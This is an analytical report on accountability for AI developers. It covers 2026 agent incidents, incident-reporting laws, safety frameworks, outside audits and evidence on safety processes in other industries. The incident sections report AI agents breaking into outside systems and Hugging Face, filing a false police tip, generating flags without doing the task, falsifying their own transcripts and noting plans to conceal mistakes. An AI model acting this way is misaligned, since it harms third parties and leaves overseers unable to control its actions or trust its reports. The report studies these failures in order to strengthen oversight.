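In one case, staff had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police learned of this only when Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The spam filter had contained the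 incident long before anyone at either organisation recognised it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's call to 7 October, 81 days after the event.

| Case | When it happened | Who found it | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | Hugging Face found the breach, and OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July | Breach public on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July |
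| Claude's three intrusions | From April | Anthropic, by 24 July | Anthropic began notifying victims on 27 July |
| German wiki | From May | OpenAI officials knew first, and outside researchers found it separately in late August | Public on 4 September |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | OpenAI, in September | Public in mid-October |
| False police tip | 18 July | Anthropic | Police told on 7 October |

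Developers found most of these cases themselves, which supports the claim that someone inside the company has to look for failures. But the list is biased towards such cases because it consists largely of what developers chose to publish. Developers also found many of the cases by reviewing old records, months after their ordinary monitoring had missed the behaviour or staff had failed to act on it.

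### Deadlines in law

Several laws now set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents to a government.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours to report.

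In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice for these models sets deadlines, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. According to The Next Web, providers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm. The code also sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. The Next Web disputes OpenAI's statement that it had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, because OpenAI has signed the code.

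These deadlines all apply to the last step of the loop, but most of the delays in 2026 came earlier. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach one day after discovering it, well within every limit. In the cryptocurrency case, a 15-day limit would have started in September, when OpenAI discovered the incident, not in June, when it happened. A deadline that runs from discovery can also discourage firms from looking for problems, as can a rule that they must fix whatever they find.

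The definitions of reportable incidents also leave out most near misses. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as critical if it causes death or bodily injury. It separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A false tip in a spam folder or a blocked login would not qualify. Aviation's reporting system collects mainly near misses and gives people an incentive to report them.

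How quickly governments share the reports also matters. California's emergency office will publish anonymised summaries only once a year, starting in 2027. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement. If it had first learned of the problem from an annual summary, it could have kept running evaluations with the same faulty set-up for many more months.

### When failures can teach

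A developer can rely on learning from failure only if the failure is visible, people survive it and can still respond, and it resembles the next failure closely enough for the lesson to apply.

AI failures can be harder to notice than aviation failures. A plane crash is obvious, but the organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed that a model had broken into their systems. Models may also hide what they do. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found notes in which the model told its future self to conceal mistakes. An incident system that depends on people noticing harm would work worst against a model that was good at hiding its actions. Searching transcripts would help only as long as they remained an accurate record of what the model was doing.

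How much a firm can learn before a disaster also depends on how many near misses come first. Suppose a hazard produces r near misses on average for every disaster, in random order, and each near miss has probability p of leading to a complete fix. The chance that a disaster comes before the fix is 1/(1 + rp).

If a hazard causes 100 near misses per disaster and each near miss has a 5% chance of leading to a fix, the chance of a disaster before the hazard is fixed is 1/6, or about 17%. Raising the 5% to 50% cuts that chance to about 2%. But if there is only one near miss per disaster, the chance is 67% when half of near misses lead to a fix, and still 50% when all of them do. Incident reporting is therefore very valuable for hazards that cause many near misses per disaster and unreliable for those that cause few.

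The Hugging Face breach was survivable. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and reported that the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face but did not affect the data of OpenAI's customers. People could not wait for a full-scale failure to learn how to prevent an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI systems. They would have to learn from precursors such as this breach, or from tests and analysis before anything went wrong.

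Whether two failures count as similar depends on how people describe them. Pilots can keep using a warning about a confusing approach near a mountain because the terrain doesn't change, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. Anthropic's three intrusions involved three models, and only the newest stopped when it realised that its target was real. OpenAI's repair of 5 July addressed one software flaw and kept the agents off the internet for only about a day after the evaluations restarted.

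OpenAI's later finding, that agents could break rules when a task looked impossible, was more general because it could apply to almost any test and any company's models. OpenAI published that analysis on 26 August, after UK AISI had already had its own incident with Mythos 5, in which a faulty prompt made the task look unsolvable in some runs.

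## Do documented processes make developers accountable for their decisions?

An investigation can establish why an agent misbehaved without establishing who should answer for letting it run. A developer is accountable for a decision if all of these exist:

- a named decision-maker with the authority to say yes or no
- a criterion fixed in advance, so that nobody can choose the standard after seeing the results
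- a record of the reasons, written at the time
- an outside check, by someone who can examine the decision and impose a consequence if it was a bad one

In some of the failures described above, at least one of these was missing. xAI traced Grok's posts about "white genocide" to an altered prompt but did not say who had altered it. Before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI had not decided how much weight to give its expert testers' doubts.

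A developer can record the decision-maker's name, the criterion and the reasons, but no document can replace the outside check, which requires a person who does not answer to the developer, can see its files and has some power over it. Birch, the careless firm in the earlier examples, has an executive in charge of risk, a written limit and management approval. A customer who obtained the paperwork would find it complete, but could do little about the lax limit except cancel the contract.

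Records are still worth having, because results are a poor guide to whether a decision was reasonable. Suppose a firm releases a model that its own staff think has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If they are right, there is a 90% chance that no disaster happens, and anyone who judges by results will then think the release was fine. To find out that the firm took this risk, an outsider needs a record from the time or a witness. Records matter less after an obvious disaster, because a court may be able to make the firm pay even if it kept none.

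### What twelve developers committed themselves to

Frontier developers publish their policies on severe risks in safety frameworks, so these are the natural place to look for who makes decisions and by what criterion. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, which had rated AI companies before, scored the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025 (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

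They took 65 criteria from a model of risk management that combines practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking with newer ones from AI. They weighted the criteria, scored every company on each one (780 scores in all), and published the quotations and reasoning behind the scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best performer on every criterion. If one firm scores 80% on audits and nothing on thresholds, and another does the reverse, each averages 40% across the two, but the ceiling is 80%. The ceiling for the twelve frameworks was 54%, three times the median, so competitors had already promised much of what the typical framework lacked.

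| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions, who challenges them and who audits them. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing frontier risks are still under development. If so, companies have less excuse for weak governance than for weak analysis.

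The frameworks were often unclear about who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic described in detail a role resembling an executive in charge of risk, and the median score on that criterion was zero. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, does specify who decides. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. An outsider can therefore tell who should have made a decision, but everyone involved holds a position at OpenAI.

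The companies' criteria were even weaker. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. For major steps such as pausing development, most companies wrote that they "may consider" acting or would act "as appropriate", which is too vague for anyone to show that they broke their promise. Several companies also measured their risk against that of their competitors, which would allow all of them to relax their standards together. Stelling and colleagues accept that loose wording may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain.

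Most companies scored near zero on committing to look for risks not yet identified. Their plans for loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, consisted largely of research they intended to do. This was a serious omission, since many of the failures developers disclosed in 2026 involved agents escaping test environments or getting around restrictions.

The reasons behind decisions were also hard to find. Some companies had weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks, without logging or explaining the changes, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a change was a sensible correction or a retreat. Companies could fix this with little effort by putting their policies under the same change control as their software.

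The assessment covers what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and gives more credit for having a commitment than for its quality. The scoring also involved judgement, so another team might choose different weights and get a different ranking. Siméon Campos, who helped write the assessment, was also the lead author of the model behind its criteria. The wording of the commitments is better evidence than the percentages because readers can check and judge it themselves.

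New laws have since added to the documentation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company's practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach. The two frameworks overlap but may define catastrophic risk differently, so anyone checking a decision would first have to find out which definition OpenAI had used.

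A criterion written in advance can still bind a company. Once a model reaches a level called Critical, the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach this level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could not easily have denied that the stronger duties applied. But the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it leaves OpenAI to judge what is sufficient.

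### The model OpenAI held back

The best case for accountability through documented tests came later that month, on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked for without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

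The decision was costly. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) is unconvinced by the suspicion that the company was merely trying to make its technology sound powerful, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

After its sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception block a launch even when other measures looked good. In September 2026 it blocked a launch for that kind of reason. This is strong evidence that a documented evaluation can change what a company does, but it is a single case, and companies have more reason to publicise a launch they stopped than one they approved despite doubts.

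The public also knows little about the standard that the model failed. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story, quotes Jain saying OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for safety and alignment, but gives no figure for the bar or the model's scores. If the bar was the performance of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, it was not very high, because Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models in UK AISI's simulations.

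OpenAI had therefore released one model that was worse than its predecessors on an outside test, and held back the next for being worse than its predecessor on internal tests. There may be a good explanation, since the tests differed, UK AISI published its finding only after GPT-6 Astra was on the market, and OpenAI may have raised its standards in between. Without knowing the criterion, an outsider can't tell which of these explains the decisions.

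OpenAI said publicly that it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. To judge whether that release was consistent with the September decision, an outsider would need to know what GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to achieve and how GPT-6.2 Astra did on the same two evaluations.

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but objects to a private company making it. The company could decide differently next time, because it gains from having the best model on the market and may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Jackson wants governments to have the power to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. A record of OpenAI's tests would then be evidence for a government's decision rather than for OpenAI's own.

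### Criticism from the man behind the safety reports

On 3 October, five days after OpenAI's announcement, *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson, who had recently resigned from the company. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft the *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches.

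A safety staffer who quit OpenAI argued that the company relies on releasing systems, watching for problems and then improving its safeguards. He said this approach guarantees occasional failures, which grow larger as the systems become more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as saying that the company, rushing from one launch to the next, was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed".

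Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which draws on a report by TechCrunch, gives more of Robinson's reasons. He wrote that he had never met a colleague with experience in keeping aircraft safe or preventing nuclear meltdowns, and that he and his colleagues were so busy they seldom had time to consider big changes. He doubted that rules and laws would be enough unless the companies' culture changed, and concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside the companies.

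Robinson wants AI companies to operate like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. That would be a much more extensive process than OpenAI has had. His account is evidence that a company can produce 12 safety reports without acquiring the habits those reports are supposed to reflect.

Part of the explanation may be that launch reports describe a model at release, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face were working in an internal evaluation. Even a perfect launch report would not have shown whether the people running that evaluation had the time and authority to stop it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organised the company's safeguards by stage, beginning with containment during research and monitoring during internal use, so OpenAI's public account now includes the period before release.

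OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied to Robinson that the company ensures its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when necessary. He also listed improvements to security, training, outside evaluation and live monitoring. OpenAI's recent conduct supports some of this, since it had paused training of its most advanced models in the second half of September and then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But the reply, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, did not address Robinson's claims about haste or about missing expertise from other industries.

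Those claims are hard for outsiders to verify. Robinson is one former employee with a strong opinion, and he acknowledged hiring a public relations firm. Other staff might describe the same years differently. But companies rarely record work pressure in a risk register, so outsiders depend on people like him to learn about it. That is a reason to protect employees who speak out, as California's SB 53 does, even when a company keeps good records.

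### Six days inside OpenAI

The most detailed outside check of 2026 followed the Hugging Face breach. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

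They had unusually good access. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. When they pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set.

They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Each agent's task in the evaluation was to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves the break-in. Agents with impossible tasks worked out how to generate the flags without breaking in, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

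The same belief led agents to look for ways to falsify their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents succeeded in places by making it appear that they had run a different command. All the falsification that the investigators saw was on a small scale, but it matters for accountability because an auditor who relies on transcripts needs to know that the agents could not have altered them. A developer would have to keep a separate log that the agents could not access and compare the transcripts with it.

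The terms of the investigation limited what it could establish.

| Matter | Terms |
|---|---|
| Period | OpenAI set it as 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July |
| Outside the scope | Earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes |
| Money | No payment, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information and limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to 30 |
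| Analysis | The investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents that METR calls often unreliable |

The investigators' free use of models seems a minor problem, since they used the models for the investigation. OpenAI's right to remove information is more worrying in principle, but METR states that, apart from the removals marked in the report, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions.

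The investigation's biggest limitation was its scope, which usefully covered what the agents did and why but largely excluded the people who supervised them. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using an earlier message board in late May, a month before the period began. To hold anyone accountable for the breach, an investigator would have to ask who knew about that sighting, who let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June, and whether the planned fixes were adequate. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check the claims in it.

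METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and its staff did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. METR acknowledges that these concerns affected some judgements during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Even an honest investigator who needs an invitation would face this problem, because a harsh report may be more useful to the public but lead to fewer invitations later.

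After the breach, METR called for independent root-cause investigations, as The Decoder reported. These work back from an event to the conditions that made it possible. Here, those conditions would include the rewards in training, the broken tasks and the warnings that did not reach senior staff, much of which fell outside the scope in August. OpenAI has published its own findings on these points, and they are fairly critical of the company, but outsiders have no independent account to compare them with. If a law gave investigators the right to enter, they would also have less reason to worry about whether the company would invite them back.

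### Who can insist on an audit?

Laws in three states and a voluntary agreement with the White House provide for different amounts of outside checking.

| Measure | Timing | What outsiders gain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | A published framework to compare with the developer's conduct |
| RAISE Act, New York | In force from 1 January 2027 | A published framework from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
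| SB 315, Illinois | In force from the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | An independent audit of each large frontier developer every year |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026, with auditors due by 31 December | An auditor whom the company agrees to hire |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks that also cover their internal use of models. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives the state some power to penalize developers, but the public can't tell from a framework alone whether a company has kept its promises. They would need transcripts, test results, or information from an insider.

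Fining a company for breaking its own promises can also discourage clear promises. If a developer has a 10% chance of breaking a precise commitment, and the fine is $1 million per violation, the commitment adds an expected cost of $100,000. A promise to act "as appropriate" adds almost nothing, if it satisfies the law. An expected $100,000 is trivial for a large company, and bad publicity would probably cost it more, but both give it a reason to prefer the vague promise. The RAISE Act, whose fines reach $1 million for a first violation, has the same weakness if those fines depend on what developers choose to put in their frameworks.

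Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Unlike METR, an auditor under this law will not need an invitation. How much the audits reveal will depend on whether the auditor or the developer chooses which records the auditor sees, including those from training and internal evaluations.

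The White House accord will produce auditors sooner, but they will have less authority. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. According to Bot Mutiny, TechCrunch called the accord a hastily written, non-binding pledge. An auditor whom a company has hired voluntarily has a commercial reason to want to be rehired, much as METR has a reason to protect its access. The accord also cannot force a company to act on a serious finding.

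All these auditors will also need a standard to audit against. If they can use only the developer's own framework, an auditor would pass Birch, whose agent makes 40 unauthorised logins per 100,000 tasks, because Birch set its limit at 100. The same auditor would fault Alder if its rate rose from 0.6 to 1.1, because Alder set its limit at 1. To hold both firms to the same limit, the auditor would need one that neither firm had written. The accord provides for minimum standards on internal controls, but these are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have hired their auditors.

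## Have required management processes reduced harm in other industries?

For decades, governments have required firms in other industries to plan and manage their own risks. The best studies of these requirements find modest reductions in everyday harms such as pollution, food poisoning and workplace injuries. Most of these studies do not clearly show that the planning itself caused the reductions, and none measures the effect on rare disasters. In 2018 the National Academies concluded that there was a lack of systematic research on which types of regulation work and under what conditions.

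### Toxic chemicals

During the 1990s, 14 US states began to require factories that handled toxic chemicals to review their production, set goals for reducing risk and draw up procedures for meeting them. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants under the new rules with plants elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. According to Stavins and Miller's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report on the wider research project, plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by 30% more than plants that did not.

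*Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (Carrigan and Harrington, 2015) reports that the difference disappeared within six years of the rules taking effect. Plants may have run out of cheap improvements, or their planning may have become routine. An explanation more favourable to the rules is that plants in other states caught up by copying what worked. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) found that information from state pollution-prevention programmes spread to plants in the same industry elsewhere.

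The plants also reported the release data themselves, and they had to report a chemical only if they used more than a threshold amount. Stavins and Miller give the example of a plant that releases 500 pounds of each of two chemicals. The next year it reports 495 pounds of the first and stops reporting the second, because it now uses less of it than the threshold. Its reported releases fall from 1,000 pounds to 495, but if it still releases 500 pounds of the second chemical, its actual releases are 995 pounds.

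Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts could come from plants that dropped below the reporting thresholds and stopped reporting. Plants in states without planning rules could also drop below the thresholds, so this does not mean that 40% of the planning effect is false. The missing reports would exaggerate the effect if the rules made plants more likely to drop below the thresholds, which is plausible for rules meant to reduce chemical use.

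The states also required plants to file public progress reports, which let outsiders compare competing plants. Stavins and Miller show that such comparisons could in theory produce the improvements they observed, so the 30% estimates the combined effect of planning and publicity.

Bui and Kapon studied a different mix of state programmes, including technical advice, grants, filing fees and penalties for failing to report, at nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years. They excluded chemicals that other rules already covered, because the Clean Air Act alone applied to about half of all reported releases by weight. They estimated that the programmes reduced releases by 11–15%. Plants responded to the fees and penalties only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

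The effect also depended on what the plants changed. *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases* (Ranson, Cox and colleagues) examined 334,000 pollution-prevention projects at 21,550 US plants. The average project cut releases of its target chemical by 9–16% in the first year. Changing raw materials greatly reduced releases, while inventory control, such as better labels and rules about shelf life, had no detectable effect.

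### Juice and eggs

In October 1996, apple juice contaminated with E. coli sickened at least 66 people in the western United States and Canada and killed a 16-month-old girl. The Food and Drug Administration later required juice makers to write the kind of plan that meat plants already needed.

Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, estimated that the FDA's juice rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year. They used outbreak records from 1998 to 2008 and difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group the rule affected with the change in a group it did not. They also judged that the rule's benefits compared well with its costs.

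However, the rule required processors not only to plan but also to treat their juice so that no more than about one in 100,000 of the most resistant germs of concern would survive. Pasteurisation is the usual way to do this. The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, which criticises the rule, argues that pasteurisation solved the problem and the planning did not. Because both requirements came in the same rule, the number of illnesses prevented cannot show how much each contributed.

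A companion study gives another reason for caution about the juice result. Minor and Parrett (2016), in *A retrospective review of the economic impact*, used the same method and years to estimate that a proposed rule on salmonella in eggs prevented 308 to 434 illnesses a year. But the agency did not finalise the egg rule until 2009, after the data end. Farmers may have acted early because they expected the rule, or the method may have picked up a decline with some other cause. In the second case, the same error could have affected the juice result. Lutter (2015), in *How Effective Are Federal Food Safety Regulations?*, examined the final egg rule and concluded that the agency's forecast of about 79,000 fewer illnesses a year had been too high.

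### Certificates and inspections

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, since replaced by ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required procedures rather than results. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) found that certified workplaces had fewer injuries than uncertified ones. The study combined records from some of the world's largest certification companies with US government injury data, as described in the working-paper version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*

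BSI, a certification company, says the study included roughly 300 certified workplaces, but it overstates the findings by presenting them as conclusive proof that such a standard benefits organisations. Firms chose whether to seek certification, and those that did may have cared more about safety to begin with. Researchers can compare each certified workplace with similar ones, but they can't match workplaces on things the data do not record, such as a manager's attitude. Because firms choose, certification can also look less effective than it is. In Spain, certification to the same standard is more common in sectors with worse accident records, and it is only loosely related to lower accident rates.

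Random assignment removes this problem. California's workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment or wages.

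The same team later studied a federal inspection programme that targeted workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate (Arnold Ventures, *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*). *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that a randomly assigned inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over the next five years.

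These are the most trustworthy results here, but they measure the effect of inspection. They don't compare workplaces with and without a safety-management process. Inspectors also check whether firms follow many specific rules, such as having guards on machines, and can fine those that don't. The results are therefore better evidence for having an outsider check AI developers than for making developers keep a risk register.

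### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is a much simpler process than any of these. The surgical team pauses three times to go through its 19 items: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and checks whether the patient has received antibiotics.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced a surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries and compared results before and after (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). Ontario then pushed all its hospitals to use a checklist and made them report publicly how often they did. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared results at 101 hospitals from the three months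 before adoption with results from the three months after.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% fell to 0.8% | 0.71% fell to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% fell to 7.0% | 3.86% fell to 3.82% |

Deaths nearly halved in the eight hospitals. In Ontario they fell by about 9%. The 95% confidence interval there runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so the fall could have been chance, but the interval rules out anything close to a halving. A true 9% reduction would still be worthwhile, since it would mean about 64 fewer deaths in the 106,370 later operations.

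One explanation is that the checklist does little and the first study overestimated its effect. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, so their figures would include the effect of any other improvement in care at the time, and staff may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching. In the hospitals in richer countries, which are most like Ontario's, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could also have been due to chance.

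The other explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams ticked the boxes without stopping to talk. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and pioneer of patient safety research, argued this in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial on the Ontario study. The figure for checklist use, well over 90% of operations, came from the hospitals' own reports.

Observers could have tested this second explanation by checking how often teams used the checklist properly. If proper use cuts deaths by a third, as it appeared to in the richer hospitals, a 9% fall across Ontario would mean that teams used the checklist properly in only about a quarter of operations. If observers had found proper use in 80% of operations, that would have been evidence against Leape's explanation.

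Nobody ran that check across Ontario, but a study of a Dutch hospital came closer. *Effects of the Introduction of the WHO "Surgical Safety Checklist" on In-Hospital Mortality* (Van Klei, Hoff and colleagues, 2012) compared deaths before and after the hospital adopted the checklist. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death were 56% lower than before adoption when staff completed the whole checklist, and not clearly different when they completed part of it or none. This fits Leape's explanation, although a checklist is also easier to finish when the patient is not in immediate danger, and such patients are less likely to die.

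Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) reduced that problem in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* by introducing the checklist to surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. A carefully introduced checklist can therefore reduce complications, but Ontario's experience suggests that a government order for every hospital to use one may achieve much less.

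### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod fleet's safety case, completed the year before, had missed the hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister the government appointed to investigate, explained how in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Fuel had most likely escaped during the refuelling and reached a pipe carrying very hot air. Separate design decisions over two decades had created the danger. The original design ran one hot pipe close to fuel tanks, a later modification added another, and the mid-air refuelling equipment created a new way for fuel to escape. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found this combination and prevented the loss.

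The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case did not expect to find hazards. The aircraft had flown for more than 30 years, so they assumed it was safe and set out to document that. Thirty years of flying is good evidence against common faults but much weaker evidence against a rare combination of a leak and an exposed hot surface, especially when the refuelling equipment was added later. UK AISI made a similar mistake when it relied on a judgement about internet access that it had made for less capable models.

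Because the people involved assumed safety, their goal became completing the document. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, presented the work as finished with more than 40% of the hazards still "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and it did not tell its customer how many hazards were in those categories. An open entry can be useful in a safety case because it identifies remaining work. But many entries in this one recommended further work only vaguely, and everyone treated the project as done.

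Three organisations shared responsibility for the safety case, and each relied on the others. The Ministry of Defence's project team commissioned it and left the technical thinking to BAE Systems. The team's independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the sign-off without checking the work properly. Additional reviewers add protection only if each is willing to find the others wrong.

The danger had existed for years before the safety case, and nobody had dealt with it then either. But a completed safety case could make people less alert to new evidence. In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still under way, a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave considered this a warning and thought the people responsible should have followed it up much further.

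### Audits and "safety work"

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a more general version of this problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Examining what an organisation does is expensive and often requires expertise that auditors lack. Checking the organisation's own system of controls is easier, so organisations produce records that auditors can check. The audit, which Power called a "ritual of verification", then reassures everybody whether or not the controls affect the work.

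Rae and Provan (2019) make a related distinction in *Safety work versus the safety of work*. Safety work is everything an organisation does in the name of safety, including meetings, forms, training and audits. The safety of work is whether people get hurt. Some safety work changes the physical conditions that cause harm, but much of it serves to show managers, regulators or customers that the organisation takes safety seriously. An organisation can do more of this second kind of safety work without making anybody safer.

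Neither work measures how much auditing or safety effort is wasted. The pollution data roughly illustrate how useful measures differ from wasted ones. Changing a plant's raw materials cut releases substantially, but better labels and shelf-life rules did not. Similarly, cutting off an AI agent's access to a shared folder changes what it can do, while Birch's file of 500 reassuring answers only gave its managers something to show a customer.

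Some safety work of this kind is still necessary for accountability, but it becomes dangerous when it replaces the search for hazards or when managers mistake a complete file for evidence of a thorough search.

### "They did not do it properly"

Defenders can reply that in all of these cases the process was not carried out properly. A hospital that ticks a box without having the conversation has not used the checklist, and a manufacturer that leaves 40% of its hazards open has not finished its safety case. Haddon-Cave broadly took this view, and recommended a stronger, more independent regulator and shorter, more practical "risk cases" written closer to the people who operate the aircraft.

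The reply is fair, but it can make the claim that a proper process prevents accidents true by definition. This happens if people treat every accident as proof that the organisation did not carry out the process properly, because then no accident could count as evidence against the process. The thin sense of "process" made some claims about necessity nearly true by definition in a similar way.

Defenders can avoid this by defining proper use before they know the outcome. For the checklist, proper use might mean that everyone in the room stops work and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurse each speak. For an AI evaluation, it might mean that the testers ran the agent in realistic conditions, someone outside the product team chose the tasks, and the approver saw the failures as well as the average score. An observer can record these things without knowing whether any harm followed.

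Since 1991 California has required employers to have a written programme for preventing workplace injuries. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2012) compared injury rates after inspectors cited employers for different violations. Rates did not clearly improve at firms cited only for lacking the written document. They fell by more than 20% over the next two years at firms where inspectors probed further and cited failures to train workers, look for hazards or investigate injuries.

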